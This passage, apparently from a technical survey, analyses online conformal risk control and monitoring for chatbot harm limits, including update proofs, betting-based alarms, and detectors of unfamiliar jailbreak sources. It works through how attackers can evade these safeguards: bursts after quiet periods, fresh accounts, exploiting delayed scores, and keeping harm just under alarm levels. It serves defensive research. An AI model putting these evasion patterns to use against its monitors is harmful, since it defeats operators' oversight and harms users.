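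Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the update to any bounded loss and any adjustable parameter. For a refusal threshold t_k, it becomes

t_{k+1} = t_k + γ(α − L_k),

where L_k is the loss of response k. (Their parameter grows with caution, so their signs are reversed.) The two versions react to harm in different ways. The original method raises its ceiling after a violation, which corrects the prediction but leaves the response as it was. The extended method lowers the refusal threshold, so the system refuses more.

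### Why the bound holds for every sequence

Suppose the automatic scorer's ratings run from 0 to 1 and the system keeps only candidates rated below the threshold. When the threshold is 0 or less, the system refuses everything, so the loss is zero and the threshold always rises at the next step. From above 0, the threshold can fall by at most γ(1 − α) in one step, so it never goes below −γ(1 − α).

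Adding up the updates for T prompts cancels all the thresholds in between:

t_{T+1} = t_1 + γ(αT − (L_1 + … + L_T)).

Solving for the average loss gives

(L_1 + … + L_T) / T = α + (t_1 − t_{T+1}) / (γT) ≤ α + (t_1 + γ(1 − α)) / (γT).

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.02, a starting threshold of 0.1 and 4,000 prompts, the average loss exceeds α by at most 0.0015. If every loss is 0 or 1, at most 405 responses are harmful.

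Gibbs and Candès bound the violation rate on both sides, keeping it within (max{a_1, 1 − a_1} + γ)/(γT) of α, which is about 0.012 for the same numbers. Most of that allowance covers violation rates below α, which don't matter for a harm limit. Feldman and colleagues likewise require the strictest setting to have a loss below α and the most permissive setting to have a loss above it. An operator who needs only an upper limit can drop the second requirement and cap the threshold at 1, because a cap can only make the system stricter.

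Stopping the threshold at 0 would invalidate the proof. Suppose an attacker's harmful responses get past the scorer whenever the threshold is above 0. If the threshold is 0.002, a successful attack would lower it to 0 instead of −0.016, and a single refusal would raise it back to 0.002. The attacker would then succeed with every second prompt. Allowing negative thresholds prevents this because the system must then refuse several prompts before the threshold rises above 0 again.

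Feldman and colleagues' main text also mistakenly omits a division by γ from the constant in their bound, which makes the bound 50 times too small at γ = 0.02. Their appendix has the correct version.

This proof contains no probabilities, so it doesn't require a fixed deployment distribution or prompts that are independent of the threshold. The weighted proof assumed both, and an adaptive attacker violates those assumptions. This proof holds even if the attacker knows the threshold, the update rule and every past score.

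The same update can limit the tail of the losses. For a VaR limit at level β, the operator again counts only whether each loss exceeds the limit, and sets α to 1 − β. For CVaR, the operator can use the fact that for any constant c,

CVaR_β ≤ average of c + max(L − c, 0) / (1 − β).

If the update treats the quantity on the right as the loss, it limits the CVaR of the losses that occurred. With β = 0.9 and c = 0.2, a refusal counts as 0.2 and a response with loss 1 counts as 8.2. The limit must therefore be above 0.2, and one very harmful response changes the threshold a lot.

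### Two hundred successful attacks

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than the ordinary conformal one, because it holds only on average over the stream. In one example, an attacker sends one attack in every 20 prompts, or 200 attacks among 4,000 prompts. The other 3,800 prompts draw harmless responses. Each successful attack lowers the threshold by 0.018, but the 19 harmless responses that accompany it together raise the threshold by 0.038. After 900 prompts the threshold reaches its cap of 1. All 200 attacks succeed, and the harm rate is 5%, half the allowed rate.

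The update makes the system more permissive during this attack, because 5% is less than 10%. Even if ordinary users also received 200 harmful responses, the guarantee would still hold.

If the attacker sends attacks one after another, the system reacts sooner. From a starting threshold of 0.1, six attacks succeed before the system refuses everything. After that, one attack in ten succeeds. But a quiet period raises the threshold, so more attacks succeed in a later burst. After 450 harmless responses, the threshold is at 1, and an attacker can then succeed 56 times in a row. The attacker can also create the quiet period by sending harmless prompts, nine of which offset one successful attack.

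A larger step size shortens the burst. Starting from a threshold of 1, only 12 attacks in a row succeed with γ = 0.1, compared with 223 with γ = 0.005. But large steps also cause what Gibbs and Candès describe as volatility, and a single harmful response to an ordinary user can then shut the system down for everyone. Gibbs and Candès chose γ = 0.005 for their experiments because it kept the levels fairly stable but could still follow the shifts.

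A cruder system that answers every tenth prompt and refuses the rest has a similar guarantee. At most 10% of prompts can lead to a harmful response, whatever the attacker does, and the system needs no scoring. The theorem alone is therefore no reason to prefer the adaptive method. The adaptive method's advantage is that it can answer nearly every prompt when prompts are harmless, but this depends on the scorer and the traffic.

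An average that matches the target is also poor evidence that the method works well, because the update makes a match almost inevitable. Feldman and colleagues applied their method to depth estimation from video, with a target of 80% coverage. The prediction intervals covered 80.00% of pixels on average, but their average width was 18 metres, which may be too wide for a car to use.

### Late and missing scores

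The update needs the loss for every response. Refusals have zero loss by definition, but people cannot rate every answer from a busy chatbot. If an automatic scorer supplies the losses instead, the guarantee covers only the scorer's ratings.

An operator could have people rate a random tenth of the answers and count each rated loss ten times. As long as the attacker can't predict which answers people will rate, the counted losses equal the true ones on average. The same sum then limits the expected harm rate to about 0.104 in the example with 4,000 prompts, though the actual rate may be higher in any one run. The threshold becomes much more erratic, because one rated harmful response lowers it by 0.198. If the threshold was at 0.1, that drop would make the system refuse the next 50 prompts.

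*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers a system that receives only the outcomes it requests. Its guarantee limits regret, the loss in excess of the best fixed choice in hindsight, but does not limit harm. When outcomes arrive up to n rounds late, the system rotates through n copies of the algorithm so that each copy receives its outcome before its next round. The regret bound grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so dividing the rounds among n copies multiplies the bound by the cube root of n, or by ten for a delay of 1,000 rounds.

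*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) contains a result closer to a harm limit. If scores arrive up to D rounds late, the long-run guarantee still holds, but constants in the bound grow by a factor of D. The experiments don't test this result, since they use scores that arrive after one round.

Delayed scores are a serious problem for a chatbot under attack. Suppose scores arrive 500 prompts late and the threshold starts at 0.1. An attacker can succeed about 500 times before the system starts to refuse, compared with six times if scores arrived immediately. As the remaining delayed scores come in, the threshold falls to about −9, and the system refuses roughly the next 4,500 prompts. A service that answers hundreds of users at once has such a delay even if its scorer takes only a few seconds.

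The panel-data method discards any outcome that arrives more than D rounds late. This would be unsafe in harm control because the hardest cases may take raters the longest. Counting a missing score as a loss of 1 would preserve the guarantee but lead to more refusals.

Late scores may also be out of date. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that delayed information helps only if it is still relevant to the new prediction. If an attack has ended by the time its scores arrive, updating the threshold on them makes the system stricter for ordinary users without stopping any attackers.

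### The cost of refusing everything

The proof also requires a threshold setting that produces little or no harm, which for a chatbot usually means refusing every prompt. If the operator answers some share of prompts regardless of the threshold, an attacker can exploit those prompts and the bound no longer holds.

Suppose 20% of prompts are attacks that succeed whenever the system is answering, and ordinary prompts draw no harmful responses. To keep the harm rate at 10%, the system has to refuse everything half of the time, so ordinary users lose half of their answers. A better scorer would avoid this by rating responses to attacks higher than ordinary ones, so that a moderately strict threshold could separate them.

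Stricter limits make the outages longer. With α = 0.001 and γ = 0.02, at most nine of 4,000 responses can be harmful, a much more useful guarantee than 405. But each harmless response or refusal raises the threshold by only 0.00002. Once the threshold is near 0, each successful attack shuts the system down for about 999 prompts, so someone who only wants to disrupt the service needs just one successful prompt in a thousand.

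Separate thresholds for each account would protect other users from these outages, but every new account would begin with its own allowance of successful attacks. At α = 0.1 and a starting threshold of 0.1, an attacker with 40 accounts could succeed 240 times before the system refused anything.

### Toxic openings in changing order

The current version of *PromptShift-CRC* tests how much similarity weights add to the online update. Opoku and Banahene grouped the 4,000 RealToxicityPrompts openings that GPT-2 had continued into four bands by the toxicity of the opening. The bands' 0.9 quantiles of toxicity range from 0.004 to 0.583. They arranged the bands in all 24 possible orders, so each stream contained three abrupt shifts. The method had to predict a toxicity ceiling that 90% of continuations would not exceed.

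A ceiling computed once from the first prompts covered 86.7% of continuations. All the online methods reached the 90% target, which the theorem guarantees to within about 0.012 for 4,000 prompts, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02. This guarantee holds for any weighting of past losses, so the weightings can't be ranked by long-run coverage. Opoku and Banahene therefore compared violation rates in the 150 prompts after each shift.

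| Method | Violations after a shift (target 10%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | 14.4% |
| Recent losses, fixed level | 11.4% |
| Online update, short window | 10.0% |
| Online update, standard window | 9.5% |
| Online update, longest window | 9.3% |
| Online update with similarity weights | 9.5% |

A window is the number of recent prompts whose losses the method uses. The full method gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, and relies on the most recent prompts if none are similar. It did slightly better than the short window, but a longer window worked just as well. After adjustment for how high each method set its ceilings, the weights improved the violation rate by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1 points.

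One reason is that the weights were nearly equal. They depended on embeddings, which group prompts mainly by topic, and a past prompt from the most toxic band received only 1.03 times the weight of one from another band. Opoku and Banahene then made the weights much more uneven, but still found no consistent gain. This change cut the effective sample size from 727 to 67 for the version that used only similarity weights and the update. They conclude that topic is a weak guide to risk and that concentrating the weights wastes data.

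The weights do help a little when the operator doesn't know how long a window to use. Short windows worked best on artificial streams and long ones on the toxicity data, while the weighted method was never the worst in any setting. DtACI, which extends adaptive conformal inference by running many step sizes at once and favouring those that have worked well, uses no similarity weights and matched or beat the weighted method in most settings.

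The long-run theorem applies to any model, but the comparison of weights used GPT-2, which is old and small, so its results may not hold for current chatbots. Repeating the comparison with Qwen2.5-0.5B and a different toxicity classifier gave similar results, but Qwen2.5-0.5B is also very small.

These results measure how well toxicity was predicted, so 90% coverage means that 90% of continuations stayed within the predicted ceiling, not that 90% were mild. The ceiling rises when the stream moves to the most toxic band, and a continuation with a toxicity of 0.5 may no longer count as a violation. In the mildest band, the ceiling is so low that a harmless continuation with a score of 0.005 may count as one.

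The operator can turn the prediction into a harm limit by withholding any response whose ceiling is above some cut-off, such as 0.5. Any response that reaches a user with a toxicity above 0.5 must then have exceeded its ceiling, so at α = 0.1 such responses make up at most about 10% of the stream. But only 4.1% of all GPT-2's continuations scored above 0.5, so a system that withheld nothing would also have met this limit.

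### When most answers are wrong

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested online updates on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. The loss was task error. Each system answered only when a confidence score was high enough, and the limit applied to errors among the questions it answered.

In the first test, Kotte calibrated on the earlier part of each dataset and tested on the later part. A fixed threshold exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 configurations, and an updated one in 1 of 25. Kotte calls this temporal shift, although only the news articles were in order of publication, and the trivia questions were in order of source document. These figures come from the original run of the experiments, and Kotte later corrected other parts of the procedure.

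The second test moved systems between datasets, for example from news articles to social media posts. With a 10% error limit, 14 of 16 runs failed with a fixed threshold, and the same number failed with an updated one at each of seven step sizes. Kotte attributes the failures to the models' high base error rates on the new data, which ranged from 40 to 84%.

A high base error rate limits how much any system can answer. Let μ be the error rate if the system answers everything, and let p be the share of questions it actually answers. At most a share α of those answers may be wrong, and at worst the model would have been wrong on all the unanswered questions. Therefore

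μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and so 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.1, the system must leave at least 33% of questions unanswered if μ is 0.40, and at least 82% if μ is 0.84. Reaching that minimum requires a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A system with a weaker score can always meet the α limit by answering fewer questions.

Online updates count an unanswered question as zero loss, so they control errors as a share of all questions rather than as a share of the answers given. If a system answers half of the questions and gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, 20% of its answers are wrong. If a harm limit α is defined in the same way, the harm rate among the answers users receive will be higher than α.

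This difference explains only part of the failures. At a step size of 0.01, errors as a share of all questions also exceeded the limit in 11 of 16 runs, although a correct update should have brought that share close to α. The update probably moves the threshold in the wrong direction. In Kotte's printed formula, the confidence needed for an answer falls after an error, which makes the system more permissive, and rises after an abstention, so a system that has stopped answering becomes even stricter. The results fit this pattern, with eight of the 16 runs leaving at most 10% of questions unanswered and five leaving at least 75%. If the code follows the printed formula, the transfer results are weak evidence about adaptive conformal inference, and the improvement in the first test is also in doubt. The minimum on unanswered questions remains valid because it doesn't depend on the update.

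Kotte also tested a monitor that receives the correct answer to every question, including those the system left unanswered. It lets the system answer only at confidence thresholds certified on past data. None of the 16 transfers exceeded the limit, and on easier streams the system answered 65 to 97% of questions. This suggests that an operator could test a system silently on new traffic before letting it respond.

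According to Kotte, the monitor succeeds because it receives every outcome, and no method that receives only the outcomes of its own answers can guarantee that the limit always holds. In the proof, an adversary waits for the system's first answer and makes it wrong, so the error rate among answers is 100%. But this adversary would defeat the monitor too, because the monitor must also allow or withhold each answer before the outcome is available. The monitor's certificate covers the average risk of all past questions above a confidence threshold, including those the system never answered. An attacker who sends harmless prompts until the monitor allows answers, and only then begins the attack, can still make the first responses harmful.

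## Detecting that a guarantee no longer applies

After deployment, an operator can monitor whether the prompts have changed or whether the risk has exceeded α. Testing the prompts requires no harm scores and can cover all traffic, but a change in prompts may not affect harm. Testing the risk checks the guarantee directly but requires scoring responses for harm.

How severe a shift looks can be a poor guide to how much it raises the error rate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a classifier on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn across them, or had the digit moved. Only moving the digit raised the error rate consistently by more than their tolerance of 10 percentage points, although it was arguably the mildest change to a human eye.

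### Tests on unscored prompts

A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts and checks whether it beats chance on held-out prompts. If the two distributions are identical, accuracy on 500 held-out prompts from each exceeds 52.6% about 5% of the time. The best accuracy any classifier can reach is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is the total variation distance between the distributions.

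In the running example, τ is 0.18, so the best possible accuracy is 59%, and a good classifier would almost certainly raise an alarm. But suppose cooking questions rise from 10% to 30% instead, and every other kind of prompt shrinks in proportion. The best possible accuracy is then 60%, so an alarm is at least as likely, even though hostile prompts have become rarer. No test on prompts can detect a model update that makes the answers worse while the prompts stay the same.

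A conformal test martingale can check for a change after every prompt. It scores how strange each prompt is, for example by the distance of its embedding from the centre of a separate set of old prompts. The p-value of a new prompt is the share of prompts so far, including itself, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the prompts are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A gambler then bets as in the method of Almeida and colleagues, but here the bet is that small p-values will be too common. One such bet multiplies the gambler's capital by 1/(2√p) after each prompt, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and one of 0.64 by 0.625. The average multiplier is 1 for uniform p-values, so raising an alarm when the capital reaches the same level of 1/δ keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most δ.

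Podkopaev and Ramdas tested such martingales on simulated data, using scores that depended on the correct labels and so contained more information than prompts alone. When the shift was already present at the first data point, the capital did not grow, because the shifted data were exchangeable with one another. When 100 unshifted points came first, in many runs the martingales still missed a shift that reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10%. Slow harmful drift and slow benign drift produced similar results. The capital can also fall again after a shift, once the new distribution makes up most of the data.

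An operator can measure how far prompts have drifted and still not know whether the guarantee holds. *PromptShift-CRC* gives a bound in which the probability of a violation exceeds α by at most about 2ΛD. The operator can compute D, the weighted average distance between past prompts and the current one, but does not know Λ, which measures how quickly the distribution of losses can change as prompts move apart. If D is 0.3, the bound allows an excess of 0.6 percentage points for Λ = 0.01 and 60 points for Λ = 1. Opoku and Banahene therefore say that the bound is not a computable certificate.

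### Tests on scored responses

An operator who scores some deployment responses can test the risk directly, but repeating an ordinary test causes false alarms. If the operator runs a separate 5% test on each day's responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Splitting δ over an unlimited series of tests prevents this buildup but greatly reduces their power. Under one standard split, the hundredth test must use a significance level of about 0.000003.

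Betting avoids the problem here too. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet against the claim that the risk is within its limit. After t scored responses with losses L₁, …, L_t, the capital is

M_t = (1 + λ₁(L₁ − α)) × … × (1 + λ_t(L_t − α)).

The bet sizes λ_i lie between 0 and 1/α, and each may depend only on earlier losses. If the expected loss of every response, given everything before it, is at most α, then each factor averages at most 1. The expected capital is therefore at most 1 even if the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 1/δ, so the gambler reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This lets the operator check after every response and stop at any time. The test also covers a VaR limit if the operator counts exceedances, as before.

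The proof doesn't assume that prompts are independent, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses prompts based on earlier responses. Timans and colleagues point out that the threshold updates in the previous section add up the same differences, L − α, but use them to move the threshold rather than to raise an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas test a different quantity, the average risk since monitoring began. They compute a lower bound on it that holds at all times simultaneously, and raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the calibration risk by more than a tolerance. Averaging makes the test slow to detect late changes. Suppose the harm rate is 1% for the first 10,000 responses and 3% afterwards, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The average takes another 10,000 responses, about 300 of them harmful, to reach 2%, and the alarm comes after that.

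### How long detection takes

Suppose the limit is α = 0.01, every loss is 0 or 1, and the true harm rate is 3% from the start of monitoring. The best fixed bet is then λ ≈ 2.02, which triples the capital after each harmful response and reduces it by about 2% after each harmless one. With δ = 0.05, the alarm goes off if three of the first 17 responses are harmful, or five of the first 127, or eight of the first 291.

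On average, the alarm comes after about 255 scored responses, seven or eight of them harmful. Half of all runs end within about 180 scored responses, but one in ten takes more than about 540. If the operator scores only one response in a hundred, users receive an average of about 25,500 responses before the alarm, roughly 770 of them harmful.

The next table gives the averages for other harm rates, using the best bet for each. An operator who doesn't know the new rate in advance will usually need longer.

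| New harm rate (limit 1%) | Scored responses before the alarm | Harmful responses among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 830 | 17 |
| 3% | 255 | 8 |
| 5% | 87 | 4 |
| 10% | 27 | 3 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports the same general pattern for a related method, where the expected detection delay is shorter when the risk has risen further.

A long safe period makes detection much slower if the bet stays fixed. After 10,000 responses at a harm rate of exactly 1%, the capital has typically shrunk to about 10⁻⁴⁰. If the rate then rises to 3%, the test needs about 7,200 more scored responses, around 220 of them harmful. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by setting each bet from the mean and variance of recent losses and betting nothing while the mean is below the limit. In their tests on images and on data from a ship's gas turbine, this method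 detected violations sooner than the other monitors that had a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the running average with the limit was often faster but raised too many false alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another remedy, which is to start a new test at every response and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. Past good behaviour then no longer delays the alarm, but the guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ responses to occur on average, which is 20 responses when δ = 0.05. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000, the operator has to set δ to 0.0001. Detecting a rise in the harm rate to 3% then takes up to about 730 scored responses on average, 22 of them harmful.

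### Combining human and automatic scores

Human scores are expensive, and automatic scorers can fail on unfamiliar prompts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. An automatic judge scores a large batch of responses, and both people and the judge score a few others. The method averages the judge's scores on the large batch, then adds the average amount by which human scores exceed the judge's on the others. If the judge's scores give a harm rate of 1% and human scores average two percentage points higher than the judge's on the same responses, the estimate is 3%. The estimate is correct on average, however inaccurate the judge is, if people score a random sample.

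Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small model that answered exam questions. At each step they had one question with a known answer and 15 that only a judge model had answered. The questions became harder at step 200, and the true error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the known answers alone. By then the model had answered about 3,500 questions since its error rate passed the limit. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at step 450.

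The gain is modest, and the test allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, so a stricter operator would have waited longer. For harm, the gain could disappear if the judge entirely misses a new kind of harmful response, because its scores would not help detect it and the operator would have to rely on the human sample.

### Recognising an unfamiliar attack

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, ask a narrower question about prompts, which is whether a stream of attacks comes from a method that the operator has already studied. They call an attack method applied to a particular model a source. For each known source, they collect the model's internal activations on attack prompts and measure how far a new prompt lies from that collection. With n_k calibration prompts from source k, the conformal p-value is

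p_k = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n_k + 1).

A small p_k suggests only that the prompt did not come from source k. An attack from one known source will often have a small p-value against every other, so an alarm triggered by any single small p-value would go off constantly. If all the p-values stay small, however, no known source explains the prompts, which is evidence of a new source. It does not show whether the attacks succeed.

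Qian and colleagues' main detector, Persist-3, averages −log p_k over the last ten prompts for each source and raises an alarm when the smallest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. A second detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream. They tested both detectors on four models and eleven attack sources, treating one source at a time as unknown. Each stream contained 1,000 attack prompts and switched to a different source halfway through.

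| Result | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown source detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| Alarm after a switch between known sources | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Alarm on streams from one known source | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 |

In shorter streams, with 40 prompts from each source, Persist-3 detected the new source after an average of about nine prompts and SR-DKW after 12, excluding streams in which the detector missed it. Detection depended almost entirely on the new source's distance from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven sources. If a new source produces the same p-values as a known one, no detector based on those values can tell the two apart, even if the new attacks succeed more often.

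In a replay of recorded attacks, Qian and colleagues added each detector to two existing guardrails and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review. The guardrails alone stopped 39.7% and 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. If the review always prevents the harmful response, the detectors would stop another 7 to 10% of those attacks, with 13 to 19 extra reviews for each additional attack stopped.

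A chatbot's traffic would be harder to monitor than these streams, which contained only attacks. Ordinary prompts would probably also look unlike every known attack, so the operator would first have to filter them out with a detector that may miss new attacks. Different attackers' prompts also arrive mixed together. Persist-3 raised a false alarm in 61% of streams that switched between known sources every five prompts. Monitoring each account separately might help, but few accounts send enough attacks to fill the window.

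### What an alarm permits

When the prompts have changed, the calibration certificate is no longer justified, but the risk may still be within the limit. The operator should therefore score a sample of new responses before taking drastic action. An alarm from a risk test is stronger evidence that the risk has exceeded the limit, because the probability of an alarm would be at most δ if the risk had stayed within α throughout. After such an alarm, the operator should withdraw the claim that the limit holds.

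After an alarm, the operator can restrict the system, for example with a stricter refusal threshold or human review, and recalibrate it. Recalibration needs new prompts and responses collected after the alarm, because the responses that triggered the alarm are a biased sample. The test stops just after an unusually bad run. For example, if the true harm rate is 3% and the alarm comes after three harmful responses in 17, estimating the rate from those 17 would give 18%.

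After an alarm, switching to another threshold that has not raised one may be unsafe. Timans and colleagues monitor many thresholds in parallel, but the false-alarm guarantee covers each one separately, and a threshold may have raised no alarm only because little evidence has been collected so far. A system with no alarms may likewise just lack evidence. An operator can bet in the opposite direction to show that the risk is below α, but the result extends to future prompts only if their distribution stays the same.

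### Attackers who stay below the alarm

Some attacks can succeed while average risk stays within its limit, and a valid monitor should not report them because the alarm would be false. For example, if the limit is 1% and a service answers a million prompts a day, with ordinary use producing harmful responses at a rate of 0.4%, attackers can obtain almost 6,000 more harmful responses each day before the rate reaches the limit.

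Attackers who push the rate slightly over the limit are also hard to catch. At 1.1%, even the best bet needs about 62,000 scored responses on average, roughly 680 of them harmful. With the bet chosen for a rate of 3%, the capital tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 1.8%, so the alarm will probably never go off. Sampling can also miss smaller attacks. If the operator scores 1% of responses and an attacker obtains 20 harmful ones, there is an 82% chance that the operator scores none of them.

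Tests on prompts do no better against rare attacks. If one prompt in a thousand comes from an attacker, a classifier that recognises every attack still tells new prompts from old with only about 50.05% accuracy. A test based on accuracy would need about 2.7 million held-out prompts to have a 50% chance of raising an alarm. Qian and colleagues also found that Persist-3 caught far fewer bursts of unfamiliar attacks when familiar attacks frequently interrupted them. Their theorems do not cover an attacker who watches the detector and adapts.

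Testing each account separately would make a persistent attacker easier to detect, but it also produces more false alarms. With 100,000 accounts and δ = 0.05, up to 5,000 accounts within the limit could trigger a false alarm. To expect no more than one in total, the operator has to raise the alarm level from 20 to 100,000. With the bet from the worked example, an account could then obtain ten harmful responses in a row without triggering an alarm, so an attacker could avoid detection by opening a new account after every ten.
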